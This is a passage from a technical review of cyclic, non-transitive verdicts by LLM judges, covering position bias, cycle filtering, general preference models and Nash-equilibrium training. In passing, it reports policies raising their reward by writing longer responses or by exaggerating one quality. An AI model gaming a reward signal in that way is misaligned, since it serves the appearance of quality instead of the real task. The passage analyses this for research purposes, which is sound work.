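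Low agreement between the model and people is equally ambiguous. If people split evenly over a pair, any judge that must pick a winner will agree with half of them, however good it is.

The two kinds of agreement cannot be compared either. If two people agree on 52.6% of pairs when they have to pick a winner, no judge can agree with one person on more than about 61%. Allowing ties raises this limit only to 69%. The 80.6% figure must therefore measure agreement with something else, such as a majority verdict.

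ELSPR's selection rule would lower human agreement on the discarded pairs even if every cycle came from a single false verdict. In a tournament with one such error, the filter usually discards the false verdict and two correct ones, each between responses adjacent in the ranking. People tend to disagree about adjacent responses anyway, so some of their disagreement on discarded pairs comes from how the filter works.

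### Close pairs and the order of presentation

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on when inconsistencies occur. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both released in 2023, to compare the outputs of 20 models on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the probabilities.

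They counted non-transitive triads in two ways. The first treats an average probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and counts every triad whose wins or ties conflict. The second has no tie range, so ties almost never occur and nearly all the violations are circular triads. The table shows the results for four sets of three models.

| Gaps in quality between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
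|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced circular triads on two instructions when the models it judged were far apart and on 23 when they were close. This difference is consistent with random error, but also with incomparable responses, since models with similar overall win rates may be good at different things.

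The order in which the judge sees two responses also affects non-transitivity. For the three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs on 217 instructions. Only one of those instructions produced a non-transitive triad, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity but isn't the only cause. They suggest that the judge also has hidden criteria that make its preferences cyclic when responses are similar.

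However, the comparison can't isolate position bias. A judge is most likely to give the same verdict in both orders when one response is clearly better, so the 217 instructions also have larger gaps in quality. And if hidden criteria often produced stable cycles, we would expect more than one cycle among the 217, where the judge's verdicts were consistent.

Showing GPT-4-Turbo each pair of answers in both orders, instead of one order chosen at random, cut its non-transitive cases by 17–44%. The cut was smallest for closely matched models, where most of the inconsistency occurs. Averaging two orders also cancels some random error, so position bias may not account for the whole reduction.

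Xu and colleagues also tried changing the judge's prompt for the three closely matched models:

| Prompt | Instructions with the same winners in both orders | Non-transitive, with ties | Non-transitive, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, with a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, with a checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |

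Reasoning before the verdict made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to position but doubled the number of circular triads. If position bias were the main cause of these triads, they should have become rarer. They may have become more common because reasoning makes the judge more certain of each verdict. When swapping the two responses changes the verdict, probabilities near 0% and 100% then average to almost exactly 50%, and a tiny deviation from 50% decides the winner more or less at random.

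If cycles came from criteria that shift between comparisons, the checklist that another GPT-4-Turbo call wrote for each instruction should have reduced them. Adding it to the verdict-only prompt made almost no difference. But the judge still gave one overall verdict per pair, so it could have chosen whichever response won on more checklist items, which can itself produce a cycle. A proper test would have asked for a separate verdict on each item.

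When averaged over all 805 instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed no cycle in any of the 1,140 possible triads of the 20 models, which is evidence against stable cycles. If one model's style regularly beat a second model's, the second beat a third and the third beat the first, averaging would have made the cycle clearer. But averaging cancels both random errors and trade-offs that differ from one instruction to the next, so this result can't distinguish between them.

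The six newer judges that Brocai and Becker tested were also inconsistent mostly on close pairs, but they never produced a strict cycle. The share of non-transitive triads had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of pairs on which the judge changed its verdict when the order was reversed, so the two measures mostly reflect the same indecision.

The direction of position bias also depended on the task. When GPT-5.4 mini's two verdicts disagreed, it favored the first text 97% of the time for school texts and 3% of the time for student essays. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that measurement to correct its verdicts on every task.

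Gupta and Kumar's results seem to contradict this, since many of their documents had at least one circular triad. But they compared summaries of the same article, which can be very similar, and a group of eight summaries has 56 triads that could be circular. Even the 17 circular triads on their most extreme document don't need a special explanation, because coin flips would produce 14 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

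### Does inconsistency predict a worse ranking?

If cycles and related inconsistencies mark errors, judges that produce more of them should rank responses less accurately. Brocai and Becker tested this with 12 results, from six judges on two sets of texts. They compared each judge's ranking with the human one:

| Measure of the judge | Correlation with ranking accuracy | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
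| Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | 0.56 | 0.198 |
| Same verdict in both orders, closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 | 0.892 |
| Same verdict in both orders, furthest quarter of pairs | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Share of non-transitive triads | −0.61 | 0.174 |

Brocai and Becker conclude that non-transitivity is a weak guide for choosing a judge. On the school texts, 27.2% of Gemma 3 4B's triads were non-transitive, compared with 10.7% of GPT-5.4 nano's, yet the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69).

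However, a correlation of −0.61 is not small, and its p-value was about 0.04 before adjusting for the five measures tested, so 12 results are too few to dismiss the link. Because the data contained no cycles, the correlation only concerns conflicts that involve ties.

Their explanation uses the Bradley-Terry model. If two texts differ in strength by Δ, reversing the verdict between them changes the data's log-likelihood by |Δ|. A reversal between nearly equal texts therefore changes it very little and tends to average out over many comparisons, while a reversal between texts of very different strength is strong evidence of a real error.

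This reasoning applies less well to reinforcement learning, because GRPO can give nearly equal responses advantages as large as it gives any others. A random verdict on a close pair therefore changes the policy's update, even though it would hardly affect a ranking of 200 texts.

### Asking again with altered prompts

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) test in a different way whether cycles mark unreliable verdicts in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*. They used MT-Bench's 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. GPT-5.2 wrote four paraphrases of every question, and a second check removed those that changed the meaning. A judge compared all 190 pairs among 20 models on each of the five versions of each question, which gave 50 graphs per category.

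Huang and colleagues then counted the cycles of three and four models in each graph, including cycles in which some arrows come from ties. In each category, they kept the 25 graphs with the fewest cycles, repeatedly drew 20 of them and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking. The table shows the average distance from a ranking based on human votes, where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed.

| Graphs used in each category | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
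|---|---|---|
| Fewest cycles overall | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| The two with the fewest cycles for each question | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| The one with the fewest cycles for each question | 0.072 | 0.086 |
| All graphs, resampled | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Random sets of 20 | 0.070 | 0.087 |

Choosing the graphs with the fewest cycles gave the best average for both judges, although it outperformed the full set of graphs in only five of the eight categories. Graphs with more cycles tended to give rankings further from the human one. The number of cycles is therefore some indication of how reliable a graph is.

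The second and third rows suggest that this information comes from cycles clustering on questions where the 20 models are hard to compare. If a cycle were mainly an accident of one run, the version of each question with the fewest cycles should have had the fewest errors, and selecting it should have helped. With GPT-5, selecting it made no difference compared with random sets. With M-Prometheus, keeping two versions of each question helped somewhat, but keeping one did not. Most of the gain came from dropping whole questions.

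The models could be hard to compare because their answers were nearly equal, because the answers were good in different ways, or because the judge did not understand the subject. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The main test also varied the users' questions rather than the judge's instructions, so a difference between two graphs may not come from the judge.

Huang and colleagues ran a control that sampled repeatedly without paraphrasing. It did much worse, at about 0.12 for both judges, and they infer that repeated sampling alone is not enough. But the control also did worse than a single unaltered prompt (0.073 and 0.095), and it is hard to see why extra samples would make a ranking worse. Some other difference between the runs may explain the gap.

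They also compared how well Bradley-Terry scores and the win rates between each pair of models predict new verdicts. Only the win rates can represent a cycle, so a large stable cycle among the models should have made them the better predictor. The scores predicted slightly better in every setting. The test is not very sensitive, though, because 190 separate win rates are noisier than 20 scores.

Repeated verdicts could in principle settle the matter. Huang and colleagues prove that a majority vote over enough independent graphs recovers the underlying verdict on every pair, and the proof does not require those verdicts to be transitive. A cycle that comes from random error will disappear as votes accumulate, while one that reflects the judge's actual preferences will remain. For a large number of responses n, the number of graphs required is about

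4 log n / log(1 / (1 − 4a²))

where a is the judge's accuracy minus one half.

For three responses, a few votes per pair remove most chance cycles if the judge is fairly accurate. With 80% accuracy on each pair, 16% of triads form a cycle after one verdict per pair, 5% after a majority of five and 2% after a majority of nine. With 55% accuracy, which is realistic for nearly equal responses, the share only falls from 25% to 24% after nine votes. A cycle that remains after a few repetitions may therefore not be stable, so the developer also has to check that it keeps running in the same direction.

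Huang and colleagues also prove that keeping only graphs without circular triads halves the number required. But if errors are independent, only about one graph in 10¹⁶ would qualify with 20 responses and 80% accuracy. This selection also assumes that a single order exists, because it would discard every graph that correctly showed a cycle.

Judges may contradict themselves in repeatable ways. The most repeatable of Pokharel and colleagues' judges was also the least consistent on most datasets, which we would not expect from random error alone. But they measured repeatability by comparing whole rankings between runs, and a ranking of hundreds of people can stay the same while individual cycles appear and disappear.

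### How much error makes no cycle

The number of cycles also gives information about errors outside them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B produced cycles in only 6.7% of four-response groups, although independent errors at its accuracy of 85.7% would have produced them in 34%. Even with independent errors, about 40% of groups would have no errors and 27% would have errors but no cycle, so 44% of the groups that contain an error would look consistent.

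If Qwen3-32B's errors were independent, it would have to judge 97.7% of pairs correctly to produce as few cycles as it did. A cycle detector built on that assumption would therefore greatly underestimate the judge's error rate.

The errors could be concentrated on a few hard prompts. In the most extreme case, the judge picks at random on 28.6% of prompts and makes no mistakes on the rest, which also gives an accuracy of 85.7%. Random verdicts produce a cycle in 62.5% of four-response groups, so 18% of all groups would have one. No other distribution of independent errors gives a lower rate, provided the judge is right at least half the time on every prompt. Concentration alone can't bring the rate down to 6.7%, so many of the errors must fit a wrong but consistent order. For example, if the judge prefers a confident false answer to the other three responses and orders those three consistently,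 at least one verdict is wrong but the group has no cycle.

The calculation depends on how ties were counted, which Liu and colleagues describe inconsistently. A caption says the accuracy excludes ties, but the algorithm counts a comparison as correct only if the judge picks the good response, so a tie counts as an error. If the algorithm is right, the judge was about 93% accurate on the comparisons it decided. If it guessed at random on the hardest 14% of prompts, about 9% of groups would contain a cycle, and ties would lower this by removing arrows. Errors concentrated on hard prompts could then explain nearly all of the gap.

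The accuracy also leaves out the three comparisons among the worse responses. These are probably harder, because the worse responses may be close in quality or bad in different ways. Independent errors on them would raise the expected rate above 34%.

Ties also complicate the comparison between prompts. The prompt that encouraged ties had the fewest cycles and the lowest accuracy, but if ties count as mistakes, the judge declaring more ties may be enough to explain both results.

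### Consistent bias

The verdicts of a judge with a strong, consistent bias can be free of cycles. Suppose E is the longest response in the five-response example, and the judge ranks it first for that reason but puts A, B, C and D in the right order. Four of its ten verdicts are false, but the graph has no cycle, so the coefficient of consistence is 1. The judge whose only mistake was picking E over B had a lower coefficient, 0.6.

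Removing cycles can even strengthen such a bias. Suppose the biased judge makes one exception and correctly picks D over E. The graph then has three circular triads:

- D → E → A → D
- D → E → B → D
- D → E → C → D

The cycles share only the arrow D → E, so exact cycle removal deletes this correct verdict and keeps the three false ones, in which E beats A, B and C. The cleaned graph therefore ranks E first, which matches the bias.

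Xu and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5-Turbo may be a real example. Position affected at least one of its verdicts on over 96% of instructions, which suggests that it could hardly tell the responses apart. Yet without the tie band, it had fewer circular triads than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest that once they averaged out position, other fixed preferences, such as one for longer responses, decided the verdicts. Such preferences rank responses consistently, though not by quality.

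Asking again, paraphrasing and adding votes don't remove these errors, because the judge repeats them every time. Huang and colleagues warn that a graph can be consistent and still misaligned with what the developer wants to measure. Swapping the order of the responses exposes position bias, but not a preference for length, style or confidence. To detect such a preference, the developer needs information from outside the graph, such as human rankings, answers that a program can check, or pairs that differ only in length.

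Human rankings also show how serious an error is. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but made mistakes on different pairs. The resulting rankings were less accurate when more of the mistakes fell on pairs that were far apart in quality. Neither the overall agreement rate nor a count of cycles would reliably distinguish a judge that confuses similar responses from one that consistently puts a bad response above good ones.

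## Training without forcing the responses into one order

Suppose a judge always picks the response that wins on more criteria, and as a result prefers A to B, B to C and C to A every time the developer repeats the comparisons. Deleting one of these verdicts wouldn't correct an error, and it would make training favor an arbitrary winner. Giving all three responses the same reward would reflect the fact that none of them is best.

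The harm depends on how often the developer makes this arbitrary choice. If the developer chooses at random each time during online training, every response comes first, second and last equally often, so the pushes average out to zero and only make the updates noisier. In offline training, the developer chooses once, and every pass through the stored data repeats the same push.

### Leaving the cycle out of training

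The simplest alternative is abstention, in which the developer drops every verdict inside a strongly connected component and trains on the rest. In a tournament, the components always form a ranking. If the judge has declared ties, two components may have no path between them, which leaves a partial order, where some pairs of responses have no order.

In the five-response example, where the judge wrongly picks E over B, the components are {A} and {B, C, D, E}. The filter keeps only A's four wins and discards the false verdict along with five correct ones, whereas exact cycle removal would have discarded only the false one. Wins minus losses are then 4 for A and −1 for each of the others, which gives advantages of 2 and −0.5. Training therefore favors A but discourages B, the second-best response, as strongly as E, the worst.

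If a tournament's only error reverses two responses that are d places apart, with d at least 2, abstention drops d(d + 1)/2 verdicts. For the judge's wrong choice of E over B, d is 3, so abstention drops six verdicts. If the judge had wrongly picked E over A instead, all five responses would be in one component, and abstention would drop all ten verdicts.

For incomparable responses, dropping verdicts is better than recording ties. In the earlier medical example, A+ is a corrected version of A, and B is a more reassuring answer. Ties between B and each of the others would pull the rewards of A and A+ together, even though A+ is better. But if the judge must pick winners and chooses A over B and B over A+, all three responses are in one component, so the rule also drops the correct verdict of A+ over A.

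No published experiment seems to have tested this rule on cyclic components. The closest evidence comes from leaving out pairs with similar ratings. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate responses from 0 to 6, then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO only on pairs whose ratings differed by at least a set margin. Varying that margin from 1 to 5 changed the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o by at most 2.4 points. They trained each version only once, so the results don't clearly show that abstaining more often helps or hurts.

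### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A developer can also keep the cycle and replace the reward model. The general preference model (GPM), which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each response a vector instead of a single number. In the smallest version, response i has two coordinates, x_i and y_i, and

score of i against j = x_i y_j − y_i x_j

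P(i beats j) = σ(score of i against j)

The score is skew-symmetric: swapping i and j only changes its sign. The probabilities that i beats j and that j beats i therefore always sum to 1, and the model has no position bias. If every y is 1, the score becomes x_i − x_j, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

If all vectors have length 1, the score is the sine of the counterclockwise angle from i to j, so each response beats those less than half a circle counterclockwise from it. We can represent the cycle by placing A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°. Each response then scores 0.87 against the next, which gives it a 70% chance of winning. The model also computes a scaling factor from the prompt, and a factor of 2.54 would raise this chance to 90%.

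With longer vectors, the model adds up the scores from several such planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k coordinates per response are enough to represent any pattern of scores among k responses. The model processes each response once, so a group of eight takes eight passes instead of 28 comparisons.

Two coordinates can't represent the five-response example, because A would have to be less than half a circle behind each of the others, and responses that all lie within half a circle can't form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that four coordinates can represent some cases of a response that beats a whole cycle, but that no fixed number of coordinates works for every cycle. Its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary reward difference to the GPM score, so a high enough reward can put A above any cycle.

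To test GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used AI ratings from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored responses separately on honesty, helpfulness and other criteria. They built cycles by using different criteria to decide different pairs. GPM predicted 100% of the resulting preferences, and a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50.0% to 62.9%. A single ranking can match at most two of the three verdicts in a circular triad, so the reward model was close to its ceiling of 67% on three of the four test sets. The test shows that GPM can learn cycles, but not that judges produce them when giving overall verdicts.

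The results on ordinary benchmarks are mixed. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench and its successor, using the best vector size for GPM and HRC.

| Base model | Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | RewardBench | 74.9% | 82.3% | not in this test |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 90.6% | 91.9% | not in this test |
| Gemma-2B | RewardBench 2 | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
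| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model prefers good responses to worse ones. A single reward can capture that preference, so the gains don't show that representing cycles helped. Huang and colleagues emphasize the part of RewardBench 2 in which several answers are equally correct. HRC scored 74.51% on that part with Llama, and both alternatives scored 73.53%. All the scores reported for that part are multiples of 1/102, so the difference appears to be one prompt.

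### Do these models train better policies?

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with two self-play methods, which reward a response for beating other samples from the same policy. They compared GPM with a Bradley-Terry reward model in 12 settings on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPM gave a higher raw win rate in all 12 settings, but a lower length-controlled win rate in 10. The policies trained with GPM also wrote longer responses, which probably explains much of the raw gain. In one case, responses averaged 3,249 tokens after the third round, compared with 1,969 for the policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model.

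Huang and colleagues report better results for HRC, which beat both alternatives as a training signal. But their best method gives the cyclic part of the score no weight in the first of three rounds and only 42% of its normal weight in the last, while giving the ordinary reward extra weight. With Gemma-2B as the preference model, the policy trained on this schedule reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than with both parts at full weight, though the cyclic part may still have helped.

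Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain. They use GPM inside GRPO with eight responses per prompt. In each plane, they score a response by averaging its scores against the rest of the group. They convert these averages into group-relative advantages within each plane, then sum the advantages across planes. Llama-3-8B trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model, and its responses were shorter.

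This gain is unlikely to come from cycles. In the cycle with A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240°, each response's average score is zero, so the method gives all three an advantage of zero, as win rates do. Umer and colleagues attribute the gain to treating each plane separately, which makes it harder for the policy to raise its reward by exaggerating one quality, such as length. They also use a controller that reduces a plane's weight when it begins to dominate.

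### A policy that no other policy beats

Another option is to change the goal of training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Let P(π beats π′) be the chance that a response from policy π beats one from policy π′. The goal is the policy

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

This treats the comparison as a game between two players who each choose a policy. If both choose π*, neither can do better by switching, so the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, π* wins at least half the time against every policy. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that such an equilibrium always exists and is also known as a von Neumann winner or a maximal lottery.

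We can calculate the equilibrium for the cycle A → B → C → A by hand. Suppose the policy produces the three responses with probabilities a, b and c. Its chance of winning minus its chance of losing is

- c − b against A
- a − c against B
- b − a against C

None of these can be negative, because otherwise another policy could win by always giving the corresponding response. They sum to zero, so all three must be zero. The probabilities are therefore equal, at one third each.

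If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium is to give that response every time. In the five-response example, A wins all its comparisons, so the false verdict of E over B does not change the equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues use a similar cycle to show how reward models can suppress diversity. Three groups disagree about three responses, and their average preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the responses almost exactly those probabilities. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives one response a slightly higher reward than the others, so a policy that only maximizes reward always produces it. In practice, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy weakens this effect.

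### Reaching the equilibrium by self-play

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) sample several responses from the policy, compare them in pairs, and reward each response with its win rate against the others. They prove that the policy can train against itself, without a separate opponent.

Win rates give no signal in a group that contains A, B and C once each, but they correct a policy that favors one of them. Suppose the policy gives A 60% of the time, and B and C 20% each. Against this policy, C wins 70% of the time, A 50% and B 30%, counting a tie between identical responses as half a win. Training therefore makes C more common. Once C is common enough, B starts winning more often, and once B is common enough, A does.

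The policy can keep circling in this way. The guarantee from Swamy and colleagues applies to the average of all the policies during training, which is impractical to store for a large language model. Always switching to the best reply is worse, since the policy would jump from A to C to B and back to A. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore penalizes large changes from one round to the next, and proves that the latest policy also converges.

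Munos and colleagues get the same kind of guarantee by changing the opponent. Their method, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy π with the reference policy μ:

mixture(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ)

It then raises the probability of responses that beat this mixture:

new policy(y) ∝ mixture(y) × exp(η × P(y beats mixture))

Here η is the step size and τ sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference. With a suitable schedule for η, the KL divergence between the policy and the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This equilibrium includes the pull towards the reference policy, so the three probabilities will be unequal if the reference favors one response. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, not neural networks.

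### Evidence for equilibrium training

Swamy and colleagues experimented on simulated control tasks, not language. When they combined the conflicting preferences of different groups into a cycle, self-play consistently found the equilibrium mixture, while the reward model always led to a single behavior.

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and had PaLM 2 Large compare their summaries. The best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons with a model trained on an ordinary reward model. The choice of training opponent mattered, since a model trained by pure self-play won 48.9% and one trained against the fixed starting model won 14.8%. But the best version was one of six settings, and the researchers say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is superior.

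Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, apply the idea without training. They sample 64 responses, estimate every pairwise preference with a preference model, and calculate the equilibrium by linear programming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compares a response drawn from the equilibrium with a reference answer, in both orders:

| Dataset | One random response | Equilibrium of 64 responses |
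|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% |

The gains of about 25 points on the last two datasets are too large to be chance, even with only 100 prompts each. However, much of the improvement may come from choosing among 64 responses, which a developer could also do by win rate.

Three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization, the method that Tsai and colleagues re-implemented, raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary offline DPO. GPT-4o also wrote the model answers, rated the training responses and judged the results, which may have inflated the gain. In theory, the method approaches a Nash equilibrium, as its name suggests, but the practical version trains on individual ratings. These ratings can't form a cycle, so the method's success isn't evidence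 for preserving cycles.

### What happens if the cycle is noise

The main objection to all these methods is that they treat cycles as real preferences. If Liu and colleagues are right that most cycles come from random errors, a method that preserves cycles also preserves those errors. The table shows what would happen if the developer had one verdict per pair and treated it as certain.

| Verdicts | Exact cycle removal | Abstention | Equilibrium |
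|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C → A | ranks the three arbitrarily | keeps nothing | A, B and C, one third each |
| Five responses, E over B is false | A, B, C, D, E | keeps A over the rest | always A |
| Five responses, E over A is false | A, B, C, D, E | keeps nothing | A, B and E, one third each |

In the last row, one false verdict makes the worst response as common as the best, while C and D never appear. Exact cycle removal would have corrected this mistake. Removal does worse only in the first row, and only if the cycle there is real.

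Weak preferences can also have a large effect. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with 95% probability, B to C with 90%, and C to A with 60%. In an uneven cycle, each response's share of the equilibrium is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.9 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C, and 0.2 for C over A, so A gets 42%, B 11% and C 47%. Deleting the weakest verdict, C over A, would put C last. If the true chance that C beats A were 49% instead of 60%, A would beat both others and the equilibrium would be A alone.

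The jump is smaller when measured by win rates. If C beats A 51% of the time, a policy that always gives A is no longer the equilibrium, but no other policy can beat it more than 51% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues therefore measure how badly a policy can lose, rather than how far its probabilities are from the equilibrium. They prove that errors in the preference model limit how well any method can do. With three equally likely responses and a typical error of 0.1 in the estimated probabilities, any method can, in the worst case, produce a policy that another policy beats at least 55% of the time.

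The usual reply is to estimate the probabilities first by asking the judge about each pair repeatedly. Distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 100 queries per pair, or 2,800 for the 28 pairs among eight responses. The developer can avoid most of these queries by repeating only the weak verdicts that close a cycle. In the example above, the developer would ask again about C and A, since a few repetitions are enough to confirm the other two preferences.

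Long self-play training may need fewer repetitions because it collects new verdicts at every step. If random error reverses each verdict with the same probability, below one half, all the margins shrink by the same factor and the equilibrium stays the same. The errors then average out over training if similar responses come up often enough. A developer who calculates an equilibrium from one set of verdicts doesn't get this averaging.
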